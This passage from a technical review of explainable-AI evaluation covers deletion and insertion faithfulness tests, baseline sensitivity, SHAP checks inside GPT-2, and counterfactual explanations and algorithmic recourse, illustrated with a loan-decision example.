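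The gradient only partly avoids this difficulty. A nonzero gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but how small depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient. In the table of three models, the gradient correctly distinguishes rising from falling at a balance of 0.5, but the applicant would still not know what happens at 0.7.

The theorem's most important limit is that it concerns someone who sees only the attributions. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models with a limited slope, random queries can detect whether a feature matters, and that the chance of missing an effect shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. If the output changes noticeably somewhere, the limited slope means it must differ over a stretch of values, which enough random queries will hit.

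This can take many queries. In their example, an analyst wants to know whether changing the values of ten pixels of a watermark by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For the rejected loan applicant, the but-for test takes only two queries, one for each feature.

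## Deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness

The but-for test takes two queries for the rejected applicant, but an image has tens of thousands of pixels, too many to test every combination. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does, and researchers usually test this by removing only the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced the usual form of this test, the deletion and insertion curves, in 2018.

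### How the curves work

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the attribution.
2. Choose replacement values for removed features, such as black for pixels.
3. Replace the top feature, then the top two, and so on, running the model each time.
4. Record the probability that the model still gives to its original prediction, and average it over the steps.

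For an input x with d features, the result is

deletion score = (1/d) Σᵢ f(x with its top i features replaced),

which is the area under the curve of output against features removed. A low score is good, because it means that the output collapsed as soon as the top features were gone. An insertion test starts from a fully replaced input and restores the features, most important first. There a high score is good.

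For the rejected applicant (C = 1, B = 0), the output to track is the probability of rejection, which starts at 1. Only two rankings are possible.

| Replacement values (C, B) | Deletion, B first | Deletion, C first | Insertion, B first | Insertion, C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A random applicant's | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 |

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the model rejects every input in the test, so replacing either feature has no effect and both rankings get the same score. With (1, 1), replacing the balance flips the decision at once, and the test correctly gives the better score to the ranking that puts B first.

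These curves depend only on the order in which a measure ranks the features. QII, marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP all rank the balance first, so all three get the best possible scores with the (1, 1) baseline. But their attributions to the credit score are 0, +0.05 and +0.20 respectively, and the test cannot help choose between these values.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, researchers often test one set of words instead of a whole ranking. In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined two metrics for a set of words r that supposedly explains a prediction:

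- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words weakens the prediction considerably. Sufficiency is confusingly named, because a low value is better and means that the selected words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Both measures are differences in the model's output, unlike the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency in Pearl's theory.

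The second metric can go wrong in the loan example. Suppose the explanation for the rejection is "good credit score", and a removed balance is replaced with 0. Keeping the credit score and removing the balance gives (1, 0), which the model rejects because the baseline balance is low. A good credit score therefore passes as a sufficient reason for rejection.

### How many metrics intervene on anything

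Unlike most evaluation metrics, deletion tests involve an intervention. Dembinsky and colleagues classified the 41 groups of metrics in their review by what each does to the model or its input.

| What the metric does | Groups |
|---|---|
| Examines only the explanation and the input | 13 |
| Observes the model's outputs or internal activity | 13 |
| Changes the input | 7 |
| Changes the model | 6 |
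| Needs data or a model with known reasoning | 2 |

Thirteen of the 41 groups rest on an intervention. Some of these only check that similar inputs get similar explanations, a test that a stable but wrong explanation would pass. The groups with no intervention include the length of the explanation and the time it takes to compute, which do not need a causal foundation.

The group that contains the deletion-type tests has 75 publications, more than half of the 143 listings under the 13 intervention groups. Only the group for comparing explanations with annotated or synthetic answers has more, at 119. These figures count publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, so they don't measure how often people use the metrics.

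### Removing features and retraining

If blacking out parts of an image changes the label a network gives it, the patches may have removed evidence the network needed, or the label may have changed because the training images had no black patches. Marginal SHAP has the same problem with unrealistic inputs. In 2018 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to address it. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the training and test sets, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with patches, the patches should no longer be unfamiliar inputs.

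A drawback of ROAR is that it tests a different model. Suppose someone deletes the balance from every loan form and trains a new program to reproduce the bank's decisions. The new program can do no better than approve everyone with a good credit score, which is right 90% of the time. If the two features were independent, with each of the four combinations making up a quarter of the applicants, the best accuracy would be only 75%. The bank's own program is the same in both cases, but ROAR's result changes because it depends on how well the remaining features in the data can substitute for the missing one.

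A misleading explanation can also score well or badly for reasons unrelated to what the bank's program uses. If an attribution led the test to delete the balance for rejected applicants and the credit score for approved ones, the retrained program could predict the decision from which value was missing. Dembinsky and colleagues warn more generally that retraining can change a model in uncontrolled ways. ROAR is a reasonable test of whether features carry information about the label, but it doesn't show that the original model used them.

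### The replacement value can decide the winner

Without retraining, the result of a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) shows that this is true even for a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so any method that ranks features by wᵢxᵢ, as Integrated Gradients does with a zero baseline, gets the best possible deletion score. If the test instead adds random noise to the features, the change in output depends on the weights but not on the values xᵢ.

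For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.6 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1, so x₂ looks more important. Adding noise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 raises the output by 1.5 on average when added to x₁ and by 0.5 when added to x₂, so x₁ looks more important. Both results are exact effects of interventions on the same model.

The paper concludes that the plain gradient is optimal under this noise, but its proof has a sign error. Noise with a positive average raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so starting with the largest weights gives the worst deletion score, and the order should be reversed. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best ranking depends on different quantities under the two rules.

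The same instability appears in experiments on large networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 images and 11 baselines. The baselines included noise, single colours, local averages and images that kept only part of the original's frequencies. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed substantially from one baseline to another, so someone promoting a method could pick a baseline that favoured it.

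Insertion rankings were much more stable on this network, but the reason is not reassuring. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only the baseline, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that the test rewards whichever method gets the network back to a recognisable image fastest. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. Even the insertion rankings changed a little on a second type of network, a vision transformer. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to fix the problem, but this did not stabilise the rankings either.

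The baselines that removed the most information also produced the strangest images, and the network confidently assigned classes to many images that contained only baseline. Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve the problem, because it can restore the deleted information. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator will replace deleted snow with more snow, and the network's output will hardly change.

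Picard and colleagues therefore construct a baseline image for each network that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This image removes more information than the usual baselines while staying closer to the training data. It is a sensible way to define missing information, but other definitions are possible, and a half-deleted image can contain misleading shapes even if the baseline contains none.

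Later work on other kinds of model found similar sensitivity. *ICE* (2026) reports that the choice of removal rule changed measured faithfulness by up to 44 percentage points for language models. 18 of its 56 English deletion configurations were "anti-faithful" compared with random rankings. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) studied models that outline objects in images. It found that insertion ranked methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broader maps, and it uses insertion only as a supplementary check.

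### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some tests for language models avoid all-or-nothing deletion by treating each word's attribution score as a probability. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept when the test keeps important words, and an 80% chance of being removed when it removes them. The test then measures how much the model's next-word predictions change.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design unfairly favours methods that give every word a high score. These methods keep more of the text, so the model's behaviour changes less. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients kept 18, and Value Zeroing, which scores a word by zeroing its representation inside the model, kept 8. Random scores ranked second of eight methods on the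 sufficiency version of the test.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the words, and they repeat the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on five data sets. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on the comprehensiveness version for both models. It got 0.919 on Llama, against 0.779 for random scores, but only 0.520 on Mistral, against 0.499. On each model, several established methods did worse than random. No method was consistently best on the sufficiency version. Most methods beat random scores there only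 when more than half of the text remained, which may be because a model needs context to do the task at all or because the top of each ranking is poor.

The paper also runs the test in two ways, which measure different causal effects. In the first, the model recomputes its attention, the weights that set how much each word draws on the others, after the words change, so the test measures the total effect of removing words. In the second, attention stays as it was for the original text, which leaves out the part of the effect that passes through attention. An explanation could therefore do well on one version and badly on the other without contradiction.

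### Training an explainer to win the test

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimised the metric directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of any image for a fixed classifier. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the top k pixels, replaces the others, and adjusts the ranking network so that the classifier gives its original prediction a higher probability. Selecting the top k pixels is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the method adds random noise to the scores and trains with a smooth approximation of the selection.

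The training used 10,000 images, and the test used 1,000 others with four classifiers. The test score was the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 |
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers. On VGG16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, a method that masks random parts of an image and averages the outputs. RISE queries the classifier about each image it explains, while Ra-NEM predicts the ranking from patterns it learned in training. Ra-NEM's scores are therefore not the best a ranking could achieve.

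The gap between 0.294 and 0.494 shows that a method can score much better on this metric by being designed to optimize it, which makes the metric a poor neutral basis for comparing methods with different goals. The gap does not show that gradients are wrong, because a gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while the test measures the effect of replacing thousands of pixels entirely.

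The choice of removal rules also favoured Ra-NEM, which had replaced pixels with zeros, a blurred version of the image, or noise during training. The main test used zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. In a further check that included noise, Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients under all three rules. The use of new images tested whether the rankings generalise to other pictures, but testing whether they generalise to other interventions would have required a removal rule absent from training.

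Dembinsky and colleagues raise a similar worry about explanations that are already built to optimise a metric. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure may stop being reliable once people make it a target. The objection is weaker if a user wants to know which pixels preserve a prediction when the rest are blurred. For that user, training on the score is as reasonable as training a classifier to be accurate.

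Even then, a single ranking may not give the best set of k features for every k. Suppose a model's confidence is 60% given only feature 1, 100% given features 2 and 3 together, and 0% given either 2 or 3 alone. The best single feature is 1, but the best pair is 2 and 3, so no ranking is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the area gives the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one, but they concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models.

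### SHAP scores and measured effects inside GPT-2

Another way to test an attribution is to measure each feature's effect separately and compare the results with the attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer.

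They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then intervened on GPT-2 itself by switching features off or increasing their activity, and measured how much this changed how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

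Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The signs of the scores matched the signs of the effects no more often than chance. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient-based method agreed much more with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them identifies the causes.

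In a second experiment, the researchers edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew what had changed. They either removed the one word that carried the sentiment or added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence. They then tested whether SHAP scores could identify the internal features whose activity had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance.

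| Edit | Finding the changed features (AUROC) | Correlation with the effects of switching features off |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inserted | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment removed | 0.520 | 0.254 |

SHAP located inserted sentiment well above chance but was almost useless for locating deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler reason may be that the deleted word is missing from the sentence SHAP explains. The paper calculates the correlations in the last column from scores for the edited sentence, and it may calculate the AUROC from the same scores. SHAP compares an input with the average input, not with the original sentence.

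These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions acted on GPT-2. For a linear probe, the SHAP scores are exact effects on the probe's output, so any disagreement with GPT-2 must have another source, such as a difference between what the probe and GPT-2 use. The disagreement is an important warning to people who study models through probes, but expecting an explanation of the probe to hold for GPT-2 is the same mistake as using the bank's program to explain who repays a loan.

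The failure on signs is also partly due to arithmetic. For the linear probe, the researchers averaged each feature's signed score over 2,000 sentences. This average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both groups of sentences come from the same data set, so the expected difference is zero and the sign of the average is mostly due to chance. The probe's weights, which are not averaged this way, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

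### When the method and the metric share a rule

An attribution that scores each pixel by blacking it out has an advantage in a deletion test that also blacks out pixels. RISE and the usual deletion and insertion curves come from the same 2018 paper, and both work by covering parts of an image. Value Zeroing has a similar advantage in a test that zeroes words. Chen and colleagues' experiment on loan defaults, which favoured marginal SHAP, was also a deletion test of this kind.

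A high score in such a case shows that the method calculated what it was meant to calculate, which can be useful to know because many methods rely on sampling and may sample poorly. The score doesn't support the choice of replacement.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, would reject most of these replacements. They define an attribution as valid only if the distribution of real data supports it, and mixing values from different inputs breaks that condition. They grant that methods which mix values have a different objective, to describe the model over its whole input space, but consider it of limited practical use. This objection is fair for a bank whose applicants never submit forms with such mixed values, but weaker for a security team that expects strange inputs.

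The best defence of deletion tests is that a fixed, stated removal rule defines an exact causal question. "What would this model output if these pixels were black?" has one answer, which can be found by running the model. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that attributions in general have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them. On this view the baseline is part of the question, so tests with different baselines can rank methods differently without contradiction. A paper can therefore mislead readers if it reports the result as "faithfulness" and states the baseline only in an appendix.

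For yes-or-no decisions, deletion tests are linked to but-for causes. If replacing a set of features flips the decision, the set must contain a but-for cause, because some minimal subset of it can be changed to flip the decision. With the baseline (1, 1), removing C and then B flips the rejection at the second step, and the removed set {C, B} contains the but-for cause {B}. It also contains C, which is not a cause, so a flip does not show that every removed feature is a cause.

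A feature can be a cause of a decision even if deleting it doesn't change the decision. Replacing features with the baseline (0, 0) never flips the decision in the example, although B is a but-for cause. Removing only a few features can also miss a joint effect, just as redrawing one input at a time does in QII.

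## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A deletion test changes a model's inputs to check an attribution. A counterfactual explanation presents such a change as the explanation. For example, it might state that the bank's model would have approved an application if the form had shown a high balance. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can mislead people about which way to change a feature. A counterfactual explanation avoids that problem because whoever produces it can run the model on the changed input. It can still fail as advice, since changing a value on the form can have a different result from making the same change in one's life.

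### Finding the nearest approved application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. Their algorithm looks for an input x′ that gets the desired output y′ and stays close to the original input x. It solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

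The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and d measures distance. In practice the algorithm finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The suggested distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between people's values of feature k and the feature's median. Dividing by it makes it cheap to change a feature that varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to concentrate the change in a few features.

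The choice of distance can determine whether a counterfactual explanation is plausible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For one Black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, a plain squared distance produced a white student with a grade-point average of 5.3, although American averages normally stop at about 4. With the weighted distance, the grade-point average stayed at 3.3, the LSAT score rose to 33.5, and the race still changed to white. The change of race is evidence that the network uses race, because otherwise it would only have added distance.

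The weighted distance can also be undefined. If 90% of the bank's applicants had high balances, the median balance would be 1 and the median gap 0, so the formula would divide by zero. The choice of distance makes no difference for our rejected applicant (C = 1, B = 0), because the model approves only one of the four possible applications. The nearest counterfactual raises B to 1.

A single counterfactual may be of no use to the person who receives it. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, therefore searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ at once. It minimises

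(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), with Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

The determinant det(K) is larger when the counterfactuals differ more. It is 0 for two identical counterfactuals and 1 − ¼ = 0.75 for two at a distance of 1, and it approaches 1 as the distance grows.

On four data sets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals received the desired output, and they were far more varied than those of earlier methods. They were also further from the original input, which is hard to avoid if they have to differ from one another. The census income data included an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week. The model would have predicted a high income for her if she had been married, held a professional degree and worked 57 hours. Mothilal and colleagues don't suggest that marrying would raise her income; they suspect that marriage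 appears in the counterfactual because married people in the data earn more.

### What the usual metrics measure

Researchers usually grade counterfactuals on five properties. With d features and k counterfactuals, common versions are:

- Validity = (number of distinct cᵢ with the desired output) / k
- Proximity = −(1/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x)
- Sparsity = 1 − (1/kd) Σᵢ (number of features in which cᵢ differs from x)
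- Diversity = the average of dist(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs
- Plausibility = log p(c), where p is a probability density estimated from the data

Definitions of the metrics vary between papers. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2024 review that counted 66 metrics for counterfactuals alone. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) reports three versions of diversity for the same set of counterfactuals.

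Only validity involves an intervention. Checking it means setting the model's inputs to c and reading the output, so a valid counterfactual proves that this change to the inputs changes the decision. If all features are yes-or-no, the nearest valid counterfactual changes only a but-for cause, because undoing an unnecessary change would give a valid counterfactual closer to the original input.

The other four metrics measure how large, varied or unusual the changes are by comparing a counterfactual with the original input, other counterfactuals or the data. None requires running the model, although some versions of plausibility use its predictions to choose which data to compare with. These properties can be good reasons to prefer one valid counterfactual to another, but they do not show what would happen if a person tried to make the change.

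For the applicant's counterfactual, (1, 1), validity is 1. If distance is the share of features that differ, proximity is −0.5, and sparsity is 0.5. Plausibility is ln 0.4, or about −0.92, because 40% of applicants have a good score and a high balance. Diversity can't be calculated for a single counterfactual. These numbers are the same in both hypothetical towns, whether balances affect credit scores or credit scores affect balances.

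*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) suggests that plausibility, together with actionability (whether people can make the change in real life), can act as a proxy for causal knowledge. This has some merit. In the census data, more than a third of DiCE's counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person any older. A density estimate should catch many of these, because few 22-year-olds have doctorates. But a high density only means that many people have these values, not that a particular applicant can attain them.

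### When a higher balance costs the applicant the loan

Suppose our applicant can raise the balance only by borrowing, and the new debt lowers the credit score. Changing only the balance on the form gives (1, 1), which the model approves. But if the applicant actually borrows the money, the result is C = 0 and B = 1, which the model rejects. The counterfactual explanation is correct and scores the same as before, yet an applicant who acts on it takes on debt and still doesn't get the loan.

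Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, solve this by searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input. An action A is an intervention in a structural causal model of the world, and x_A is the set of feature values that the person would have after taking it. If h is the bank's model, the problem is to

minimise cost(A), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x),

where A must be something the person can do. They distinguish between features that cannot change, such as race, features that people can act on, such as a balance, and features that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score.

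Finding x_A requires a counterfactual about one person, which Pearl's method computes in three steps. The borrower is from the version of the first town where the score follows the balance for 80% of people and moves the opposite way for the other 20%.

1. Abduction: use what is known about the person to infer the hidden factors. Someone with a high score and a low balance must be in the 20%, so C = 1 − B.
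2. Action: replace the equation for the feature that the person acts on. Here B becomes 1, whatever determined it before.
3. Prediction: calculate everything else from the new equations. C = 1 − 1 = 0, so the decision is A = 0 × 1 = 0, a rejection.

An action's side effects can also help. In one of the paper's examples, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But people here save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount, which abduction gives as 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500 for this person. If the salary rises by $10,000 to $85,000, the predicted balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, so the raise alone is enough for approval, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

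According to the paper, the raise takes about half as much effort as the extra savings. That figure depends on measuring effort as a share of each feature's range in the data, and plenty of people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise. The general result doesn't depend on the scale. If the nearest counterfactual corresponds to a feasible action that works, the search for the least-effort action includes that action, so the one it finds cannot take more effort.

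Karimi and colleagues also state that acting on a nearest counterfactual guarantees a new decision if and only if the features acted upon affect no other features. The "if" part is right. In the second town, where a higher balance leaves the credit score alone, the applicant can safely follow the explanation. The proof of the "only if" part shows merely that the person will generally end up with different values from those in the explanation, and those values may still be good enough. In the same example, raising the salary to $100,000 is another counterfactual. It would also increase the balance, so the applicant would more than qualify for the loan.

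The researchers tested the causal method on real German credit records with four features: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal method instead recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. The paper estimates that this takes 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, the actions from earlier methods required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. Nobody carried out any of these actions, and the researchers fitted the causal equations to the same records by linear regression, so the reductions in effort are real only if those equations are right.

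### Advice without the true equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues addressed that weakness the same year in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020). They proved that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee that it will work unless they know the true structural equations. Neither more data nor experiments would help. For example, no experiment on the population could distinguish the two versions of the first town, but the advice to fill the account is right in the version where this applicant's credit score stays high regardless, and wrong in the borrower's version.

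The paper presents two methods for giving advice that will probably work. Both assume a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. The first assumes that each feature equals some unknown function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to average over the functions that fit the data, and it leaves a safety margin when those functions give different results.

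The second method makes no assumption about the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant on the features that the action cannot affect. In the loan example, filling the account can affect the credit score, so the method has to ignore the applicant's current score. It predicts an 80% chance of approval in both versions of the town. That is correct for the population, but this applicant's chance is 100% in one version and zero in the other. The average is more appropriate when the hidden factors may change before the next application than when they are stable facts about the person.

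The methods were tested on a simulated loan system with seven features, where the effect of each action could be calculated. Each cell gives the percentage of people for whom the recommended action worked, then its average cost.

| How the method gets its equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, 15.8 | 100%, 11.0 | 100%, 15.2 |
| Best linear fit | 19%, 15.4 | 80%, 11.0 | 94%, 15.6 |
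| Best flexible fit (kernel regression) | 41%, 15.6 | 87%, 11.1 | 92%, 15.1 |
| Gaussian process | 100%, 18.0 | 100%, 11.7 | 100%, 16.3 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94%, 23.7 | 95%, 12.0 | 100%, 17.9 |

The 19% is surprising because the actions require almost the same effort as with the true equations. This is probably because the action requiring the least effort only just crosses the bank's threshold, so a small error in the equations leaves the person slightly short. With the Gaussian process, the recommended actions avoid this by requiring a little more effort. The 19% is the worst result in the table, and even the linear fit usually worked with the random forest.

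What the paper calls "validity" is the percentage of recommended actions for which the model gives the desired output for the values that the person would really have after acting. This differs from the validity of a counterfactual, which only requires that the model give the desired output for the changed input. The paper's measure has a clear causal meaning at the level of the world, but researchers can rarely calculate it outside a simulation.

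A 2021 review by Chou and colleagues found that counterfactual algorithms in general lacked a causal basis. The exception was this method, the only one they knew of that worked with any model and derived its counterfactuals from structural causal models. Amir-Hossein Karimi, the first author of both recourse papers, later argued that every kind of explanation requires the true causal model. His recourse results support that claim for advice about what to do, but they do not show that a statement about the bank's program requires the true causal model.

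### Metrics and users' ratings

Even if the usual metrics do not measure whether advice works, they might predict whether people find an explanation good. Mothilal and colleagues used a simple classifier as a stand-in for a person. They trained it on a handful of counterfactuals to predict the model's decisions on nearby inputs, and it often did as well as LIME. They said the real test would have to involve people.

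*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated metrics with the judgements of 167 people recruited online. The study used 85 counterfactuals from three data sets, which cover whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each participant rated 12 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings into one quality score.

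Only one metric had a statistically significant correlation with that score across all the counterfactuals. This was the trust score, which compares a counterfactual's distance from examples of its predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. Its correlation was 0.307, while the other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations differed between the data sets, which the averages do not show. For mushrooms, several metrics, including the number and size of the changes, correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

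The direction of these preferences is less certain than the paper suggests. On its rating scale, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If the researchers did not reverse it, a negative correlation means people liked larger changes, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. The main finding, that the correlations are weak, holds either way.

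Combining the metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average. In their main example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best model accounted for a third of the variation. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because each data set contributed only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, very few for fitting a model with up to seven inputs. The study could reliably detect only large effects within a data set, and all of its counterfactuals came from one method.

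Like the System Causability Scale, these ratings record how people feel about an explanation. Someone could be satisfied with the advice to put more money in the account, follow it, and still be refused the loan.

### Which methods trade one metric for another

The metrics also conflict with each other. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 data sets, using the same data preparation and the same models to be explained. No method was best on everything. The main results for methods that explain one decision at a time were:

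| Method | How it searches | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF and CCHVAE | With a generative model of the data | Near-perfect validity, high plausibility | Larger changes than CADEX |
| CADEX | By adapting adversarial examples | Smallest changes | Lower plausibility, less reliable validity on mixed data |
| DiCE | For several counterfactuals at once | Fewest changed features | Lower plausibility |
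| CEGP | Towards typical members of the desired class | Few changed features | Slowest, at 474 seconds on average |
| SACE | From similar past cases | Close fit to the data | Large changes |

The original method of Wachter and colleagues was fast and made small changes, but its counterfactuals could fall in regions with little data. The benchmark also included methods that recommend the same change to everybody. One of them, AReS, succeeded for only 17% of people in the census income data, while a method that makes separate recommendations for different groups did much better.

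These comparisons are useful to someone who already knows which property matters. A developer looking for errors in a model may want the smallest change, even if the result is unrealistic, while someone explaining a decision to a customer would probably prefer a realistic one. Furman and colleagues describe counterfactuals as "actionable guidance", but their benchmark measures validity, distance, sparsity, plausibility and running time, so a method could rank first on every measure and still recommend that our applicant borrow.

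### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Defenders of counterfactual explanations can reply that an explanation does not have to also give advice. Wachter and colleagues gave three purposes for their method: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning how to get a different one in future. They acknowledged that they used no causal model and treated the features as independent, and that unexpected links between features could undermine the third purpose, for example if a higher income comes with a change of career. They argued that the first purpose is unaffected.

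When the purpose of an explanation is understanding, the reply holds as long as the explanation describes the model that made the decision. Given this applicant's credit score, the bank's program rejected the application because of the low balance, and that is true regardless of any facts about debt or saving. A bank that updates its model therefore has to keep the old version or produce the explanation when it makes the decision.

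When an applicant contests a decision, the reply holds if the dispute is about what the form says or how the program uses it. If the bank recorded the balance wrongly, correcting the entry is the intervention that the explanation describes, and the applicant gets the loan. The exception is when the error has spread to other entries. In the first town, banks report balances to the credit bureau, so the wrong balance may also have affected the credit score, and correcting the balance could change the score.

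A counterfactual can also reveal grounds for a complaint. In a data set about bail decisions, DiCE showed that a model would have changed its prediction for an African-American defendant if only the defendant's recorded race had been changed to "Caucasian". This is direct evidence that race affected the model's output. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because some other change may just have been smaller. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias.

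The reply means that the explanation may not work as advice for changing future decisions. The advice is still safe if the person can make the change, the change does not worsen other inputs, and the bank keeps the same model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could also contractually promise a particular outcome to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set time, which would remove much of the risk. If the terms mentioned only the balance, our applicant could borrow the money and get the loan despite the lower credit score.

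The two sides disagree less than the criticism implies. Karimi and colleagues, who showed how such advice can fail, still recommend counterfactual explanations for checking data and for testing models for fairness and robustness. They would prefer to call these explanations "contrastive", because "counterfactual" suggests a causal model and the explanations don't use one.

The wording of an explanation can also mislead. Wachter and colleagues' formal definition includes the condition that all other variables stay constant. In their example, a bank tells a customer that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This statement leaves out the condition, and a customer could easily take it as a promise.

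## Necessity and sufficiency scores

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision. Necessity and sufficiency scores give the probability that a change would reverse it, for one person or a group. They come from legal and medical disputes about causation, such as how likely a chemical is to have caused a particular patient's disease.

### Pearl's two probabilities

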